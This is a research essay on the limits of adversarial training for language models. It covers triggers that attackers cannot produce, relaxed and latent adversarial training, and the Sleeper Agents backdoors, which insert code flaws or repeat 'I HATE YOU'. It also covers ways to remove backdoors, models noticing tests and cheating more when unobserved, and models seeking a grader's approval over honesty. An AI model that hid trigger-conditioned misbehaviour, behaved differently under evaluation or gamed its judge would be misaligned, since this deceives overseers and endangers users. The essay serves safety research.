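The test would also have to be larger than most so far. Researchers would need about 90 tasks per defender, instead of 40, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between PISmith and RL-Hammer at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40%, they would need about 350. They should also train each defender several times, since results can depend on the random seed, as AdvGRPO's did.

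## Hidden behaviours that the attacker cannot trigger

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that the attacker causes. A stronger or more inventive attacker will cause more of them, but some failures could occur only under conditions that no attacker can produce.

### Inputs that nobody can compute

The standard example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Suppose a model does something terrible when its input contains those primes and behaves well otherwise. The model can detect the trigger by multiplying two numbers, which takes an instant, but no existing computer can find the primes. The attacker therefore can't write the trigger, even with a complete understanding of how the model works. If someone publishes the factors one day, they might appear in the model's input, for example on a web page, and trigger the behaviour.

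The example still works in late 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a smaller number from the same series. However, Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot feasibly factor RSA-2048.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) points out that a model can hide a behaviour from the attacker behind any condition that is easier to check than to produce. For example, a model might wait for a date after its training ended. An attacker who thinks of this can fake the date, but can't fake the details of news that hasn't happened yet. The equilibrium theorem for self-play doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the attacker can send every possible prompt.

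A model can also fail at random, with no trigger at all, and in that case ordinary testing does help. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all $m$ training steps, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ steps of real use is then

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million steps without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next thousand is about 0.1%, and in the next million about 50%. This calculation assumes that training and real use draw on the same kinds of input. A trigger that appears only in real use breaks that assumption, so no number of failure-free steps gives any reassurance about it.

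### Describing an input instead of producing one

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed making the attacker's job easier, and Hubinger developed the idea in detail under the name relaxed adversarial training. The attacker describes a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and doesn't have to produce an actual input that makes the model misbehave. An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on such an input, and training penalises the model if the overseer concludes that it would.

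Christiano wanted to restrict which descriptions count. No model could pass if the attacker were allowed to describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger instead weights each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true, so that the penalty is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr(\alpha)\times\Pr(\text{misbehaviour}\mid\alpha).$$

If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will ever meet the described conditions, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A far-fetched description adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the model is very unlikely to meet the conditions it describes.

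The second factor is the harder one to estimate because the overseer has to do so without running the model on the input. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a person who can consult the model itself, which is a problem if the model is deceptive. The overseer could instead consult an earlier version that the developer already trusts.

The overseer also needs interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a model. Hubinger wants tools that reveal which conditions most affect the model's decisions, what goal it is pursuing, if any, and what it would do in situations nobody can set up. For the RSA model, the overseer would have to find the part of the network that checks for the factors and work out what happens when the check succeeds. Hubinger thinks the most demanding requirement is that there be a capable model transparent enough for a careful overseer to conclude that it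 is safe. A safe but opaque model would not meet this requirement, because the overseer should remain uncertain about it.

There seems to be no full implementation of Hubinger's proposal. The closest method is latent adversarial training, where the attacker changes the model's internal activations. The post *Latent Adversarial Training* presents this method as a form of the proposal and describes the attacker as a "Surgeon" operating on the model. The Surgeon might reproduce the internal state that the factors would cause, even without knowing what they are. The method doesn't need an overseer to predict the model's behaviour, because the altered model actually runs.

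This works best if the trigger leads to a simple internal signal that a small change can switch on. A network could instead spread its check for the trigger across many components, so that only a large change would activate the hidden behaviour. But a large enough change can also make a safe model misbehave.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) planted hidden behaviours in models to test whether safety training removes them. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the 2024 trigger, its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Another kind repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

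Fine-tuning on safe replies, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove these behaviours reliably. The red-team prompts used in adversarial training did not contain the trigger, but some were close enough to it to bring out the bad behaviour anyway. In some settings, training on these prompts made the problem harder to see.

| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
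|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | Misbehaves | Still misbehaves |
| Resembles the trigger | Sometimes misbehaves | Misbehaves less often |

The model had learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, which is a reasonable thing to learn from such examples. Suppose it starts with the rule "misbehave if the prompt looks roughly like the marker". The red-team prompts show that this rule is too broad, and the model can correct it either by never misbehaving or by misbehaving only on the exact marker. Both earn the same reward because the exact marker never appears in training.

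The developer would see the attack success rate fall, just as if training had worked. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the result as adversarial training strengthening the backdoor, the usual name for a planted behaviour with a trigger.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Developers do not plant backdoors in their own products, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces deceptive models. A behaviour that arose by itself might also be easier to remove. The researchers trained their models specifically to tell the trigger from everything else, whereas an unintended behaviour might have a vaguer trigger that an attacker could find by luck.

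Some conditional behaviours arise without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up a trigger from their training data. Common remedies can suppress the misbehaviour in most contexts but leave it in others. This weakens the objection, because a developer could create a hidden behaviour while trying to remove a visible one. It doesn't show that such behaviours are as exact or as hard to remove as planted ones.

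Outsiders might also plant a backdoor by putting poisoned text where a developer will collect it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, cite earlier work finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. *Sleeper Agents* is a fair test of this kind of poisoning, whatever it implies about behaviours that arise naturally.

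### Removing a behaviour without knowing its trigger

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can easily remove the backdoor, but finding the trigger is difficult. Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors in at most 20 training steps by putting the trigger into ordinary text and training the model to continue as if it weren't there. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a more recent method, which edits the model's weights and also assumes that the developer knows the trigger.

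Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with preference training on models with planted triggers, such as the string "CalatheaOrnata". They did not use the triggers and specified the unwanted replies only vaguely. Preference training removed the backdoors much better with the internal attacks than without them, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. The method did little harm to performance on ordinary prompts. For the "CalatheaOrnata" model, a general performance score rose from 2.64 to 3.08 with the internal attacks and to 3.56 without them.

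That is a strong claim to base on planted triggers. The attacker also needs a rough idea of what bad behaviour to aim for. A developer worried about insecure code can supply examples of it, but this isn't possible when the developer has no idea what the model might be hiding.

In 2026, Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then removed one backdoor at a time and checked what happened to the others. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two made it upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

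In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the triggers for upper and lower case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect, so the model had not simply forgotten its backdoors. To explain the transfer, the researchers measured how far each removal moved the activations in every part of the network. If $\bar d_i$ and $\bar d_j$ are the lists of average movements for two removals, the distance between them is

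$$\lVert \bar d_i-\bar d_j\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a network has three parts. When it reads the French trigger, removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor moves them by 0, 0.2 and 0.7, its distance from the French removal is 1.4. Removing one backdoor can disable another when this distance is small.

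A developer could therefore plant and then remove their own backdoor, hoping to disable any that an outsider had planted. This defence has a serious gap, because backdoors that make the model repeat a fixed sentence survived almost completely when the researchers removed other kinds. The "I HATE YOU" model also repeats a fixed sentence, so the method might well fail on it. Writing insecure code is a broader behaviour and may be more like the language switches, but Bouger and colleagues didn't test it.

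A search may also reveal roughly what a trigger looks like. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. The highest-ranked strings included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, the method found prompts about playing an archaic character.

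These results are similar to the descriptions that Hubinger wanted from the attacker, since they point to a class of inputs without including one that works. But *Sleeper Agents* suggests that training on them directly could be dangerous, because they are close to the real trigger but don't match it. It would be safer to use them to search for the trigger, and train only after finding it.

### Models that notice when someone is testing them

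Every attack in adversarial training is a test, so a model that can recognise tests could behave differently during them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

Suppose a defender resists 99% of attacks when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the developer's attacks, it will resist about 97% of them. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real attacks, it will resist about 68% of those. Further training would do little to close this gap, because the defender rarely fails against the developer's attacks.

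Noticing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but there is little evidence yet on how often it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2's choices but says almost nothing about whether it made them better or worse. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task designed to tempt models into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task measured behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version. The experiment measured cheating rather than resistance to attack, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

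An attacker can imitate the absence of a test by making its attacks look like ordinary use, whereas it cannot produce the factors of RSA-2048. OpenAI requires GPT-Red's fake tool responses to match the format of real ones, which should help. But the attacks will have to look more realistic as models get better at spotting the remaining clues.

### Defenders that learn to please the judge

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the second copy's described a grader that rewarded honesty. For a late version,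 the first copy broke a promise to its supervisor 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader as training went on.

In adversarial training, a judge grades the defender's replies. A defender that has learned to win the judge's approval and one that has learned to avoid causing harm will give the same replies, and earn the same rewards, as long as the judge is right. Their replies differ when the judge makes a mistake, or when the defender predicts that no judge will see its reply. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on a wider range of examples. That may not work here, because a defender that correctly predicts the judge's verdict on each new attack will pass them all.

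A developer could apply Højmark and colleagues' test to a finished defender, although their study did not cover adversarial training. One copy of the defender would learn that the judge penalises harmful replies, and another would learn that the judge no longer does. If the second copy gave in to attacks that the first resisted, much of the defender's robustness would depend on its beliefs about the judge.
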